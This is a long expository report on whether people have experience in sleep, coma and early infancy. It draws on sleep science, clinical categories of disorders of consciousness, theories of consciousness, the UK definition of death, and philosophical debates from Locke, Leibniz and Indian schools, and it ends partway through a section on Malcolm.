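# Experience in sleep, coma and early infancy

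## The states in question and the terms needed to discuss them

Most of what is known about human consciousness comes from people describing their own. Sleepers, patients with severe brain injuries and newborn babies cannot do this while in those states, so philosophers, sleep scientists, neurologists and developmental researchers must find other ways to tell whether these people are experiencing anything.

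An adult who has been asleep for an hour has reached N3, the deepest stage of sleep. If someone wakes him, he may describe a dream, or he may say, perhaps wrongly, that he was experiencing nothing. In an intensive care unit, a woman whose heart stopped three days ago lies with her eyes closed and does not squeeze the doctor's hand when asked. She may never be able to say what, if anything, she experienced during those days. On another ward, a baby is an hour old. She is probably awake and may well be feeding, since in *Effects of different doses of synthetic oxytocin on neonatal instinctive behaviors*, a study of 154 newborns, the babies in the comparison group opened their eyes about four minutes after birth, sucked effectively at about 40 minutes and fell asleep at about 80. She will not talk for a year or so, and by then she will remember nothing of today.

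### Experience and its usual companions

This report concerns *experience* in sleep, coma and early infancy. A person has an experience, which philosophers call phenomenal consciousness, when there is something it is like for them to be in a state, such as having a toothache or dreaming of falling. In *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond*, Bayne, Seth and colleagues argue that tests for consciousness should target experience, and they warn against testing for intelligence or voluntary action instead. A person has the *capacity for experience* if their brain is able to produce experience, whether or not it is doing so now. Someone in dreamless sleep, if such sleep occurs, has this capacity but is not having any experience.

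In ordinary waking life, several other things accompany experience so regularly that people treat them as evidence of it, but the link between experience and any one of them can fail.

Dreams show that people can have experiences while asleep, and that these experiences need not concern their surroundings. Ordinary dreams are therefore called *disconnected experience*. Luppi, Cain and colleagues (2021) add in *Mechanisms Underlying Disorders of Consciousness* that wakefulness is probably not enough for experience either, since some brain-injured patients sleep and wake in cycles but show no sign of awareness.

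*Responsiveness* means reacting to the outside world in a way others can observe. The everyday example of experience without responsiveness is sleep paralysis, in which the muscle paralysis of REM (rapid eye movement) sleep briefly continues after a person wakes, leaving them aware of the bedroom but unable to move. Rarely, patients are also aware but unable to move during surgery, because a drug has paralysed them and the anaesthetic has failed to make them unconscious.

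Anaesthesia also provides the best example of experience without memory. Before giving the paralysing drug, an anaesthetist can inflate a cuff around one upper arm so that the drug never reaches the hand, and then ask the patient to squeeze. In a study of 338 young adults by Lennertz, Pryor and colleagues, 11% responded after the breathing tube was in place. Thirteen people responded to a command but not to a nonsense sentence, while four did the reverse. This suggests understanding, though the difference was only just statistically significant. According to the University of Sydney's press release, *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be ‘conscious’ following intubation*, nearly half of the responders also signalled that they were in pain. None of the patients remembered the commands afterwards.

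Attention, the brain's selection of some signals over others, is a harder case. When a cue is flashed to one eye only, people usually cannot tell which eye it was, yet the cue can steer their attention. *Reflexive attention can be driven by monocular cues without conscious access* presents this as selection without awareness. *No need to invoke ‘unconscious attention' to explain the perceptual advantage* argues that researchers should rule out simpler sensory explanations before making such claims, but it accepts that attention and consciousness can separate. It is less clear whether anyone has experience with no attention at all. In the virtual-reality experiment of *Using virtual reality to induce multi-trial inattentional blindness*, people absorbed in a task often failed to see things they were looking straight at.

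The last term is self-consciousness. Some users of the psychedelic drug 5-MeO-DMT say that their self vanished while experience went on. Day and Zahavi (2026), in *Psychedelic ego-dissolution*, reviewed 411 such reports and concluded that the thinnest kind of self-consciousness, the bare fact that an experience presents itself to someone, probably survives. The dispute is about this thin kind. Both sides accept that experience can continue when people stop thinking about themselves or feeling that their body is their own, so a baby does not need a concept of herself to feel cold.

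### Sleep

Sleep researchers tell the stages of sleep apart by recording brain activity, eye movements and muscle activity at the same time. The criteria below come from the American Academy of Sleep Medicine, as given in *A dream EEG and mentation database* (Wong, Herzog and colleagues, 2025). Non-REM (NREM) sleep covers stages N1 to N3.

| Stage | Brain rhythms | Eyes | Muscle tone |
|---|---|---|---|
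| N1 (sleep onset) | Slowing towards 4–7 cycles a second | Slow rolling | Reduced |
| N2 (light sleep) | Spindles (short bursts at 12–16 cycles a second) and K-complexes (single large waves) | Still | Lower |
| N3 (deep sleep) | Trains of large waves at 0.5–4 cycles a second | Still | Minimal |
| REM | Low, fast, close to waking | Rapid movements | Near-complete paralysis |

The large waves of N3 are *slow waves*, in which groups of neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer sheet, alternate between firing and silence. Over a night a healthy adult passes through four to six cycles of roughly 90 minutes each, usually from N1 through N2 to N3, then back to N2 and into REM. N3 fills much of the early cycles and may be missing by morning, while the REM periods lengthen from a few minutes to half an hour or more towards waking. N2 takes up about half of total sleep. Sleepers report dreams after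 waking from every stage, though most often from REM, so it is a mistake to use "REM" and "dreaming" as synonyms, as people sometimes do.

### After severe brain injury

Doctors classify patients with severe brain injuries on two scales, arousal and awareness. Arousal is wakefulness, which they judge by open eyes and sleep–wake cycles. Awareness is consciousness of oneself or one's surroundings, and *Can she hear me?* equates it with what philosophers call subjective experience. Awareness as doctors measure it matches subjective experience less closely than that, because at the bedside they can only assess responsiveness, by looking for behaviour.

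A patient in a *coma* has neither arousal nor awareness. The eyes stay closed, nothing wakes the patient, there is no sleep–wake cycle, and any movement is reflex. *Disorders of Consciousness, Language and Communication Following Severe Brain Injury* gives the duration as a few hours to about four weeks, after which a surviving patient has either recovered or moved into one of the states below. The exception is the "induced coma" of intensive care, a deep anaesthesia that doctors maintain with drugs for as long as they judge necessary. Almost none of the people said to have spent years in a coma, or reported in newspapers to have woken from one after a decade, were comatose for that long.

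In *unresponsive wakefulness syndrome*, arousal has returned but signs of awareness have not. Its older name, the vegetative state, is still common. The patient's eyes open for part of the day, and the patient may yawn, grimace or cry, but does nothing that an observer can recognise as purposeful. The newer name has the advantage of describing only what doctors see. Some of these patients have *covert awareness*, meaning that brain recordings show them following commands although their behaviour never does. Many papers call this cognitive motor dissociation.

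A patient in the *minimally conscious state* shows "minimal but definite behavioural evidence of self or environmental awareness", a standard definition repeated in *Pharmacological treatments in disorders of consciousness*. The signs of awareness come and go. A patient may follow a moving mirror with her eyes one day and not the next, or sometimes lift a finger when asked. Neurologists add "plus" to the diagnosis if the patient shows signs of language and "minus" if not. Patients leave the category once they can communicate reliably or use everyday objects properly.

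*Locked-in syndrome* resembles these conditions but is a disorder of movement. Damage low in the brain, typically to the front of the brainstem, prevents nearly all voluntary movement but leaves the mind largely intact. Most patients can still blink or move their eyes up and down, and can use these movements to answer questions and even write books.

*Brain death* is the permanent loss of brain function, including that of the brainstem, which drives breathing. To diagnose it, doctors need a known cause, a deep coma, no brainstem reflexes (the pupils, for example, do not respond to light) and no attempt to breathe when they take the patient off the ventilator. The heart can keep beating while a machine supplies oxygen. Most legal systems count brain death as death, and on any mainstream account the capacity for experience is permanently lost.

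### Before and after birth

Doctors count pregnancy in weeks from the mother's last period. The embryo is called a *fetus* from about ten weeks until birth, usually at around 40 weeks. A *preterm baby* is one born before 37 weeks, and with intensive care some babies born at 22 or 23 weeks now survive. A *newborn*, or neonate, is a baby in the first 28 days after birth. An *infant* is a child under one year, so newborns are also infants. A preterm baby at 28 weeks and a fetus at 28 weeks have brains of about the same age but live in different surroundings, so researchers compare them to separate the effects of growth from those of birth.

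Newborns sleep for about 14 to 18 hours a day, in stretches of two to four hours spread over day and night. Roughly half of this is active sleep, the early form of REM sleep. Brain recordings from newborns are therefore often made during sleep.

Nobody doubts that newborns have arousal, since they cry and have sleep–wake cycles. *Typical and disrupted brain circuitry for conscious awareness* describes their awareness as unknown. Part of the difficulty is that the adult criteria rely on commands and speech, so even a healthy newborn fails every item that requires language. Still, of the 247 specialists who responded to *A survey of views about infant consciousness*, 186 held that newborns are typically conscious, 21 held that they are not, and 40 were agnostic.

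### Recordings and theories

When behaviour provides too little evidence, researchers study the brain, mostly by four methods. EEG (electroencephalography) uses electrodes on the scalp to measure the small voltages that arise when many neurons are active together. MEG (magnetoencephalography) measures the magnetic fields produced by the same electrical activity. fMRI (functional magnetic resonance imaging) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which follow neural activity with a delay of several seconds. Transcranial magnetic stimulation sends a magnetic pulse through the skull to activate a patch of cortex, and EEG records how the activity spreads. The *perturbational complexity index*, or PCI, measures how varied and widespread that response is.

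Theories of consciousness are meant to explain why any such measurement should bear on experience. *Consciousness science* (2025), by Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth, cites a review that found more than 200 approaches. Four theories come up most often in work on sleepers, patients and babies.

- *Global workspace theory* holds that information becomes conscious when it enters a widely connected network, in humans mainly frontal and parietal, which makes it available to memory, speech and planning all at once.
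- *Integrated information theory* identifies experience with a certain causal structure in a physical system, one whose parts affect each other as a whole in a way that they would not if they were separate.
- *Recurrent processing theory* ties conscious perception to feedback, in which signals run back from later sensory areas to earlier ones. A single forward sweep through the same areas is not enough.
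- *Higher-order theories* hold that a mental state is conscious only if the person also represents being in that state, for instance by registering, without words, that they are seeing red.

They give different dates for a baby's first experience, and none of them commands general assent.

### Signs tested on people who can report

A *marker* is a measurable sign, in behaviour or in the brain, whose presence raises the probability of experience. Researchers find markers by comparing people who report experience with people who report none, or the same people at different times. *Dissociations between neural activity and conscious state* describes a common procedure, in which researchers record healthy volunteers as they pass into deep sleep, or surgical patients as the anaesthetic takes hold, and then look for similar changes in patients with brain injuries. Researchers develop every marker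 in use in this or a similar way, among adults who can eventually say whether they experienced anything, and then apply it to people who cannot.

Bayne and colleagues call validation the hardest part of the enterprise. Validating a marker requires knowing its *sensitivity*, the share of people with experience in whom it appears, and its *specificity*, the share of people without experience in whom it is absent. Measuring either requires already knowing who has experience. Specificity is harder to measure because it depends on clear cases of people without experience, which sleep does not reliably provide. Wong and colleagues note that a sleeper who reports no experience may have had none or may have forgotten it.

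Suppose that a test of covert command-following has a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 95% (both numbers are invented for this example), and that a doctor initially gives a patient a 50% chance of having experience. If the patient passes, the probability rises to about 86%. If the patient fails, it drops only to about 42%, because patients can fail for many other reasons, such as being deaf, asleep during the test or no longer able to understand speech. Negro and Mudrik argue in *Testing for consciousness beyond consensus cases* that in many cases a failed test should not lower one's confidence at all. That seems too strong for a marker that nearly everyone with experience displays, but it is right for command-following in newborns. No newborn can pass, with or without experience, so a failure is no evidence either way.

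Researchers can justify using a marker on people who cannot report in a few ways. They can argue that it is a variant of a sign everyone already accepts. Covert command-following has this kind of support, since following a command with the brain is close enough to following it with the hand, but this argument covers only people who understand commands. Researchers can also derive the marker from a theory, but then it is only as good as the theory, and the theories need testing on cases where the presence of experience is in dispute. Bayne and colleagues prefer a step-by-step approach, in which researchers would run several markers together, first on people who can report, then on groups fairly close to them, and adjust their trust in each marker according to how well it agrees with the rest. The model is the thermometer, which people first trusted because it agreed with how hot or cold things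 felt, and later used to correct their sense of touch.

The plan is sensible, but it requires judging which groups are close. An injured adult's brain once supported experience but is now damaged, sometimes in the areas that generate the marker. A newborn's brain is undamaged but still developing, and its signals are slower and differently shaped for reasons that may have nothing to do with experience. Markers can also disagree within one person. Bayne and colleagues imagine an infant whose brain reacts to a break in a complex pattern of sounds but who fails a test of neural complexity, and it is not obvious which result to believe.

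Some patients recover, which allows a partial check on tests for experience. Negro and Mudrik say that PCI has been outstandingly successful at predicting which patients will recover, although a later recovery does not prove that the patient was having experiences when tested. Newborns don't allow a similar check, because almost all healthy babies grow into children who talk about their experiences, whether or not they had any in their first hour. A test at birth therefore has no difference in outcome to predict.

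## What it means for experience to be interrupted, reduced or absent

When a nurse says that a patient "isn't conscious", she may mean that he is asleep and will wake, that he is barely aware, or that he will never experience anything again. To tell these apart, we need to know whether a person is having experiences now and whether he has the capacity for them.

Experience is *interrupted* when a person has stopped having it but keeps the capacity for it. It is *absent*, in the strong sense, when the person lacks that capacity, either because it has not formed yet or because injury has destroyed it. It is *reduced* when the person has experience but less of it in some respect, which the speaker should specify.

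Most of the confusion comes from the different senses of the word "capacity". McKilliam (2020), in *What is a global state of consciousness?*, describes three ways of being unable to speak a language. An infant has not learned one, most animals could not learn one, and an anaesthetised adult has learned one but cannot use it at the moment. Similarly, McKilliam can bake cookies, but sleeping McKilliam can't. Both statements are true because the first is about the man and the second is about the man in a certain state.

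The philosophers Tim Bayne and Jakob Hohwy and the neuroscientist Adrian Owen use "standing capacity for consciousness" to mean the lasting kind of capacity. In *Response to ‘Minimally conscious state or cortically mediated state?’* (2018), they argue that this capacity is what fundamentally separates minimally conscious patients from vegetative ones. They were answering the neurologist Lionel Naccache, who had proposed renaming the minimally conscious state after the cortical activity behind the patient's behaviour, because the diagnostic criteria establish that activity for certain but consciousness only by inference. They replied that families ask whether the patient is having experiences, not whether a movement came from the cortex. They admit, though, that the bedside criteria may draw the line in the wrong place, particularly for patients whose only sign of consciousness is fixing their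 eyes on something or following it.

Bayne has also compared the capacity for experience to a car's capacity to reach a speed it has never reached. If a car can do 200 kilometres an hour but has never gone above 110, its top speed is still 200, even when it is parked with the engine off. A heap of parts has no such top speed, even if a mechanic could build them into the same model. In the same way, a brain has the capacity for experience if the structures that produce experience are in place and need only ordinary waking to set them going. A brain that must first grow or rebuild those structures can, at most, acquire that capacity.

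### Five ways to have less

"Reduced consciousness" can mean any of the following.

- The person experiences fewer things at once. Someone under sedation may hear a voice and feel a hand but miss the rest of the room.
- What the person experiences is fainter. The philosopher Peter Fazekas and the neuroscientist Morten Overgaard split this into intensity, specificity and stability over time, so that a figure in fog can be dim, or vague, or keep dissolving.
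- Episodes are shorter. A patient might surface for ten seconds an hour, and those seconds could be as full as anyone's.
- The person loses contact with the surroundings, as in dreams, which can be very vivid.
- Thought or self-awareness drops out. Dreamers rarely wonder why dinner with the family has turned into a jump off the Eiffel Tower. McKilliam cites a finding that researchers usually cannot tell a genuine dream report from one spliced together out of several.

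None of the five implies any other. McKilliam imagines a vegetative patient whose only experience is a perfectly clear pain. He uses the case against a proposal to measure a person's consciousness by the clearest thing they experience, under which this patient would be exactly as conscious as someone wide awake. The case also matters in practice, because calling a patient's experience "minimal" may mean only that there are few things in it, and one of those things could hurt badly.

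Reduced experience is also different from reduced capacity, though the two are easy to confuse. McKilliam contrasts snorkelling over a coral reef with queueing at a vehicle licensing office. The second experience is much less rich, but the person in the queue is just as awake and could take in the reef if it were there. Conversely, someone who dreams of waking up and getting dressed may have an experience indistinguishable from really doing so, but cannot check it against the world. McKilliam therefore defines states such as wakefulness and dreaming by what a person in them can experience, attend to and use, regardless of what is in their mind at the time.

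### Whether there is a single scale

Researchers disagree about whether consciousness has a level that can rise and fall. Hospital practice makes the idea seem natural. Doctors using the Glasgow Coma Scale score a patient's best eye-opening, speech and movement and add up the points, and it is easy to read a higher total as "more conscious". Bayne, Hohwy and Owen argued against the idea of levels in *Are There Levels of Consciousness?* (2016), and their paper started the current dispute.

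One argument is that having a point of view does not come in degrees. McKilliam develops this by comparison with colour. One shirt can be brighter than another, but the drab shirt is no less coloured, since every shade is fully a way of being coloured. Similarly, a dull experience is fully an experience. *The Negative Semantic Argument* (Brains Blog, 2020) applies the same reasoning to sleep. A person can be half awake, but there is definitely something it is like to be half awake.

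Their other argument is that states of consciousness can't always be ranked, because they differ along several dimensions. Some dimensions concern which contents enter consciousness, and others concern what the person can do with those contents, such as reason about them, remember them or act on them. If one state is higher on the first kind and lower on the second, neither state is higher overall. Bayne and the neuroscientist Olivia Carter later gave the example of psychedelic drugs, which seem to make perception and imagination richer while impairing attention and the will.

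Lee (2023), in *Degrees of Consciousness*, rejects both arguments. States that vary along several dimensions can still be compared, as states of health can. One person may have lower blood pressure and another lower cholesterol, and it may be pointless to ask which is healthier, yet both are healthier than a man with pneumonia. *What does it mean for consciousness to be multidimensional?* (2024), a review of the dispute, also concludes that some pairs of states can have a clear order even if others have none. To the claim that experience is simply there or not, Lee replies that a property can have a sharp lower limit and still come in degrees above it. A rod is either straight or bent, but some bent rods are more bent than others. Lee thinks that the right theory of consciousness will settle whether consciousness is like this, and that most current theories imply that it is. More recently,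 Lee and Mankowitz, in *The Gradability of 'Conscious'*, have argued that it makes sense to ask whether some creatures are "more conscious" than others.

The proponents of integrated information theory, the most committed defenders of a single quantity, equate the amount of consciousness in a system with Φ (phi), a measure of how far the system's causal power over itself exceeds that of its parts taken separately. Researchers can calculate Φ only for very small systems, so for brains they use proxies such as the perturbational complexity index. Giulio Tononi, who originated the theory, accepts that a large enough grid of simple logic gates could have an arbitrarily high Φ while processing nothing. Most people will find it hard to believe that such a grid could be more conscious than they are, and Φ doesn't measure what neurologists mean by a patient's level of consciousness.

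Lee seems right that "more conscious" can be a meaningful phrase. It applies fairly well to one patient recovering from an injury, who tends to gain on every dimension together, but badly to comparisons between the groups discussed here. Unlike a dreaming adult, a newborn who is awake and feeding is in touch with her surroundings, but she can't follow a story as the adult can, and no one has given a good reason for weighing one ability against the other. A test can be useful without a scale of this kind. A smoke alarm that responds to the density of smoke is good evidence of a fire but poor evidence of its size, and a complexity score could be informative about the presence of experience in the same way.

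### Descartes, Locke and Leibniz on the sleeping mind

Experience can be interrupted only if a mind can stop and start, which René Descartes denied. He held that thinking, which for him included feeling and sensing, is the essence of the mind, just as taking up space is the essence of a body. In his view, a mind that stopped thinking would therefore stop existing. When Antoine Arnauld challenged him about infants in the womb, Descartes replied that their minds think from the moment they join the body, but that nobody remembers these thoughts because they leave no trace in memory.

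In *Of Ideas in general, and their Original*, the opening chapter of Book II of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, Locke argued that it is circular to claim the soul always thinks. By the same reasoning, he wrote, anyone could suppose that all watches think while they tick, and so prove that Locke's watch was thinking all last night. He held that thinking is to the soul what motion is to the body, "not its essence, but one ...". We know from experience that we sometimes think, so something in us must have the capacity to think, but it does not follow that we always exercise that capacity.

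Locke's evidence that the soul does not always think was dreamless sleep. People woken from it cannot say what they were just thinking. Locke also knew a scholar with a good memory who said he had never dreamed until he had a fever in his mid-twenties. To the reply that sleepers think and then forget, Locke objected that this needed better proof than assertion, and that thoughts which vanish as they occur would be as useless to the soul as reflections are to a mirror. Neither the lack of reports nor the uselessness of such thoughts settles the question, since people do forget some experiences at once and a useless experience can still be real. But Locke was right that those who claim sleepers always think must prove it, because a theory about the essence of the soul is not evidence that a particular sleeper was thinking.

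Locke also argued that if Socrates' soul has pleasures and pains at night that waking Socrates neither knows nor cares about, then Socrates asleep and Socrates awake are two persons. But the same reasoning would imply that surgical patients who squeezed a hand to signal pain, and later remembered none of it, were different people from the ones who woke up in the recovery room, which is false.

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz answered Locke almost line by line in *New Essays on Human Understanding*, which he finished around 1704 and never published. He sides with the Cartesians, arguing that no mind is ever wholly idle, just as no body is ever wholly at rest. At every moment, he says, we have countless perceptions that are too small, too many or too unvarying to notice. When we hear the roar of the sea we must be hearing each wave in it, since "a hundred thousand nothings can't make something".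 He also argues that the loudest noise would never wake a sleeper who had not perceived its quiet beginning.

Leibniz's argument from waking is a good one, but it establishes less than he needed if the subject is experience. It shows that something in a deep sleeper registers sound. A modern physiologist would agree, but would add that a brain can do this without its being like anything for the sleeper. Leibniz himself allowed for this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottfried Leibniz* describes his view that the simplest of the mind-like substances he called monads, such as those in plants, perceive without sensation or consciousness, and notes that he compared their condition to ours in a stupor or a dreamless sleep. On that reading, he and Locke could agree that a dreamless sleeper has no experience, and disagree about whether some lower mental activity continues. But his preface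 also credits even the soundest sleepers with a "feeble and confused sensation", so he may have wanted to claim more than that. Whether people experience anything in dreamless sleep is now partly a question for laboratory research.

### Surviving the gap

If experience does stop, something must make the person who wakes the same person who fell asleep. Leibniz thought tiny perceptions did this, because they preserve traces of a person's earlier states even when the person doesn't remember them. Memory alone is a poor explanation, since most people believe they were once newborns, though nobody remembers being one.

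In *The Phenomenal Self* (2008), the philosopher Barry Dainton starts from the waking stream of consciousness, in which each moment's experience runs into the next without a noticeable break. He takes this continuity to be the best case of a self persisting, but dreamless sleep interrupts it. He therefore identifies the self with a system of capacities for experience, which can remain when experience stops. Two capacities that exist at the same time belong to the same self if activating both would produce experiences that the person has together, such as hearing a voice while seeing a face. Capacities that exist at different times belong to the same self if they are linked by a chain in which each could have contributed to a single unbroken stream with the next. A sleeper survives the night because at every moment the brain could have produced experience that would have flowed into what followed.

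Dainton's account suits sleep well and doesn't require the sleeper to remember anything. It has trouble with cases where the capacity for experience disappears for a while. If an injury destroyed someone's capacity for experience and surgeons later rebuilt it, the continuity Dainton relies on would be broken, and the patient who woke would apparently be a different person. People who think that a person is a living human organism avoid this problem, because the organism existed throughout.

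### Sleepers, coma patients and a fetus that has never woken

Dreamless sleep is a clear case of interruption, because a loud enough noise would restore experience within seconds and nothing in the brain needs repair.

Coma is harder to classify than sleep because the word covers many different conditions. A patient with a drug overdose may have an undamaged brain that will work again once the liver has cleared the drug. Experience is then interrupted, as in sleep, only for longer. In another patient, the connections that experience depends on are permanently lost, and the capacity for experience is absent. Between these cases are patients whose brains are swollen, or whose neurons are alive but too short of energy to fire normally, and who recover over weeks. There is no agreed line between regaining the use of a capacity they still had and rebuilding one they had lost. "Reversible coma"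 is therefore ambiguous, because it means that experience can return, whether or not the capacity for it was there all along.

A doctor at the bedside usually cannot tell which kind of patient she has. She has to estimate whether the condition is reversible, because that depends on what happens later. She also cannot directly observe the standing capacity that Bayne, Hohwy and Owen describe, and a patient can have it now without showing any of the behaviour that the diagnosis requires.

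If a fetus late in pregnancy has the necessary wiring but has never been awake or dreamed, its capacity for experience is unexercised. It has had no experience to interrupt, but the capacity exists and has never been used, which makes Bayne's car a useful comparison here.

The closest available comparison for judging whether a fetus has the capacity for experience is a preterm baby of the same age who is awake in an incubator. This comparison assumes that birth does nothing except wake the baby. If birth also causes a change in the brain that experience requires, the fetus did not yet have the capacity. There may also be no exact day on which the capacity arrives. Most philosophers have held that experience is either present or absent, with nothing in between, but Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that there are borderline cases. A brain that develops over weeks is an obvious place to look for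 one.

### Why a sleeper still counts

Almost everyone thinks that painlessly killing someone in dreamless sleep would wrong the sleeper. This is a problem for a crude version of the view, held by many people, that a being matters morally in its own right only because there is something it is like to be that being. A dreamless sleeper is having no experience, so the crude version implies that killing him while he slept would wrong nobody. Bioethicists have used cases of patients in reversible comas to work out how to avoid this conclusion, mostly in arguments about abortion.

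One view is that killing a sleeping person is wrong because the sleeper still has the capacity for experience. David Boonin appeals instead to desires in *A Defense of Abortion* (2003). He argues that people go on wanting things they are not thinking about, much as they go on believing that Paris is in France, so a man in a coma still wants to live. Don Marquis argues in "Why Abortion Is Immoral" (1989) that killing is wrong chiefly because it takes away a future the victim would have valued, and the sleeper has such a future.

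The three answers, which appeal to desires, capacity and future, agree about an ordinary sleeper or a patient who will wake with his memories intact. They disagree about a patient whose injury has wiped out all his memories, beliefs and wishes but who will wake and build a new life. He has no surviving desires, but he has a capacity and a future. If the injury has also destroyed the capacity, and doctors can regrow the tissue in a few months, only his future clearly remains. Most people would still be reluctant to kill him, which counts in favour of Marquis. But the same reasoning protects an embryo with no brain, as Marquis intended, and many people who feel sure about the patient do not feel sure about the embryo. Someone who wants to treat them differently has to say it matters that the patient has already lived as a person and the embryo hasn't. That is reasonable, but it relies on the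 patient's past, which is not part of the answers based on capacity or future.

The capacity answer is probably the most useful for the people discussed here, since it covers sleepers, many coma patients and newborns without requiring them to want anything. A patient's moral standing bears on whether we may let him die or use him for our own purposes, but whether he needs pain relief at a given time is a separate question, which depends on whether he is, or might be, having experience at that time.

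### The capacity for consciousness in the definition of death

British doctors diagnose death under *A Code of Practice for the diagnosis and confirmation of death* (2025), in force since 1 January 2025. In it, the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges defines death as the "permanent loss of the capacity for consciousness" together with permanent loss of the capacity to breathe. Both are lost when the brainstem permanently stops functioning. The Scottish Intensive Care Society's *The UK Definition of Death* explains that the main centre for breathing lies in the brainstem, and that the ascending reticular activating system, the network that generates and maintains the conscious state, runs through it. A patient could therefore lose the capacity for consciousness while parts of the cortex were still alive. Doctors in the United Kingdom confirm about 1,500 deaths a year by neurological criteria,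 while a ventilator keeps the patient's circulation going.

Both halves of the definition are needed. A patient with a high spinal injury may never breathe unaided again, but she is alive and may be talking. A patient in unresponsive wakefulness who will never have another experience is also alive, and he breathes on his own. The Code also uses "consciousness" more broadly than philosophers do when they mean experience. It lists arousal and wakefulness, alongside the ability to feel and to have subjective experience, among the forms of consciousness that a dead person lacks. A patient who opens his eyes each morning would therefore not meet the first half of the definition either.

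The word "permanent" replaced "irreversible", which the 1998 and 2008 editions had used. Suppose a dying woman has asked doctors not to resuscitate her. For a short time after her heart stops, someone might conceivably be able to restore her circulation and save her brain. Because nobody will try, the loss is permanent before it is strictly irreversible. The Academy argues that "permanent" is clearer, fits what happens in most deaths and matches the usage of a growing number of other countries. A critic could object that whether someone is dead should not depend on what other people are going to do. To guard against the worst abuse of this, the Code requires whoever confirms the death to be satisfied first that no appropriate treatment could still benefit the patient.

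Because the definition of death requires the loss to be permanent, it also excludes patients under deep general anaesthesia with paralysing drugs, who can neither wake nor breathe unaided until the drugs wear off. The definition applies at every age, and the Code includes special guidance for babies from 37 weeks of corrected gestation. Taken literally, the definition implies that a baby a few hours old has a capacity for consciousness.

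## What a missing memory or report shows

A woman wakes at seven, remembers nothing since she turned off the light, and concludes that she experienced nothing in between. Spelled out, her reasoning has six lines:

1. She reports no experience from the night.
2. If she had had an experience, her brain would have stored a memory of it.
3. She would have kept that memory until morning.
4. She would have been able to retrieve it when she tried.
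5. She would then have reported it.
6. So she had no experience during the night.

People usually state only the first and last lines of the argument, but the conclusion depends on all four lines in between, and each of them can be false.

A person may have no memory of an experience because the brain did not store it. In *Dreamless Sleep, the Embodied Mind, and Consciousness* (2015), the philosopher Evan Thompson points out that some anaesthetics, at certain doses, stop memories from forming while leaving the patient aware. Patients on low doses can converse by hand signals and later deny that they were awake.

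A person may store a memory and then lose it. For *The onset of childhood amnesia in childhood* (2014), Patricia Bauer and Marina Larkina recorded three-year-olds talking with their mothers about recent events, and asked the same children about those events years later. Children aged five to seven recalled more than 60% of the events, but children aged eight or nine recalled fewer than 40%. The older children had experienced the events they forgot, since they had described them at three.

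A person may also have a memory of an experience but be unable to retrieve it. For example, a man says at breakfast that he did not dream, but an hour later seeing a bicycle reminds him of a long dream about one.

People may also fail to report what they remember. Sleep researchers usually ask for anything that was going through the sleeper's mind. Thompson suggests that someone who felt calm during sleep, but had no thoughts or images, might reasonably answer "nothing". He would also ask people what they were feeling.

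A missing memory can be good evidence that there was no experience, depending on how likely the person was to remember and report one. As an invented example, suppose there is a 50% chance that a sleeper was having an experience just before the alarm, and that nobody reports experiences they did not have. If sleepers report such experiences 90% of the time, an answer of "nothing" lowers the probability to about 9%. If they report them only 20% of the time, it falls to about 44%, and if they never do, it stays at 50%. This is why researchers wake people and immediately ask about the last few moments, which is a much better test than asking about the whole night at breakfast.

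### Advaita Vedānta and Nyāya on "I slept well"

Indian philosophers were arguing about this inference more than a thousand years before Locke. One side, which included the Advaita Vedānta school, held that awareness continues in dreamless sleep. The earliest known version of its argument is in a commentary on the *Yoga Sūtras* from the third or fourth century. Śaṅkara, the best-known Advaita philosopher, started from what people say when they wake. *Dreamless Sleep and Soul* (Prasad, 2000) gives the translation "I slept happily and I do not remember anything of that state".

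Advaita philosophers argue that a person who wakes and says she slept happily and knew nothing is remembering this, not inferring it. People can remember only what they have experienced, so she must have experienced both the happiness and the not-knowing while she slept, which means awareness was present.

Philosophers of the Nyāya school, who specialised in logic, replied that she is making an inference so quick that it feels like memory. Their standard example of an inference is that there must be fire on a hill because there is smoke, and wherever there is smoke there is fire, as in a kitchen. The sleeper similarly infers that she knew nothing because she was not awake and her senses and mind had shut down, and anyone in that condition knows nothing, as after a blow to the head.

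The Advaitins then asked how she knows that she was in that condition. If her reason is that she knew nothing, her argument is circular. If her reason is that her senses now feel refreshed, she must already have learned that senses feel refreshed after being idle. But she has never observed her own senses being idle, because she is asleep whenever they are. K. C. Bhattacharya, a twentieth-century defender of the Advaita view, held more generally that nobody can infer an absence of knowledge without having once been directly conscious of such an absence.

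The sleeper has more evidence than this rejoinder assumes. She has watched other people sleep and seen that they do not answer, and she can see from the clock that eight hours have passed. From this she can infer, without remembering it, that her own senses were idle. She cannot infer in the same way that she had no experience, because the other sleepers' silence shows only that they were unresponsive. She needs the four premises about storing, keeping, retrieving and reporting to infer that, so the Nyāya conclusion is no stronger than those premises.

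Both schools also had reasons for their answers that had little to do with sleep. The Advaitins identified the self with pure consciousness, so, like Descartes, they had to hold that it never lapses. Nyāya philosophers held that consciousness is a quality the self has only when the senses and mind present it with an object.

Thompson adopts the Advaita argument without this view of the self. He uses it against a definition popular among neuroscientists, that consciousness is what disappears in dreamless sleep and returns when we wake or dream. To undermine this definition, he only needs it to be possible for somebody to remember correctly what dreamless sleep was like. He accepts that many apparent memories of dreamless sleep are mistaken and that a night may include stretches with no experience.

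The possibility is hard to deny, but it is a modest conclusion. People with insomnia often say they were awake when recordings show they were asleep, so impressions of the night are fallible, and a sense of having slept peacefully could arise on waking from how the body feels at that moment. Even a correct memory might cover only the last few seconds of sleep, and remembering nothing is not the same as remembering an experience of nothing. Prasad makes a deeper criticism of the Advaitins, objecting that they infer past bliss from a present feeling of relaxation and treat a lack of knowledge as knowledge of something called "nothing".

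In a commentary on Thompson's paper, the philosopher Jennifer Windt distinguished reporting no experience from reporting an experience that had no object. She also argued that sleep scientists have to trust both kinds of report when conditions are good, because otherwise they could never compare experience with its absence. Thompson agrees in his reply, *Steps Toward a Neurophenomenology of Conscious Sleep* (2015), but he had also warned that forgetting does not prove a lack of consciousness. Researchers' need for an assumption is not evidence that it is true. The short delay between waking and being asked gives partial support for trusting a report of no experience.

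### Malcolm and Dennett on whether dreams are experiences

People may also seem to remember experiences they never had. The American philosopher Norman Malcolm argued in *Dreaming* (1959) that dream reports do not describe experiences had during sleep. He said we ordinarily call people asleep because of how they look and behave, without considering what is happening in their brains. In his view, a person who is conscious of anything is by definition not sound asleep, so the dreams people have while sound asleep cannot be conscious experiences.

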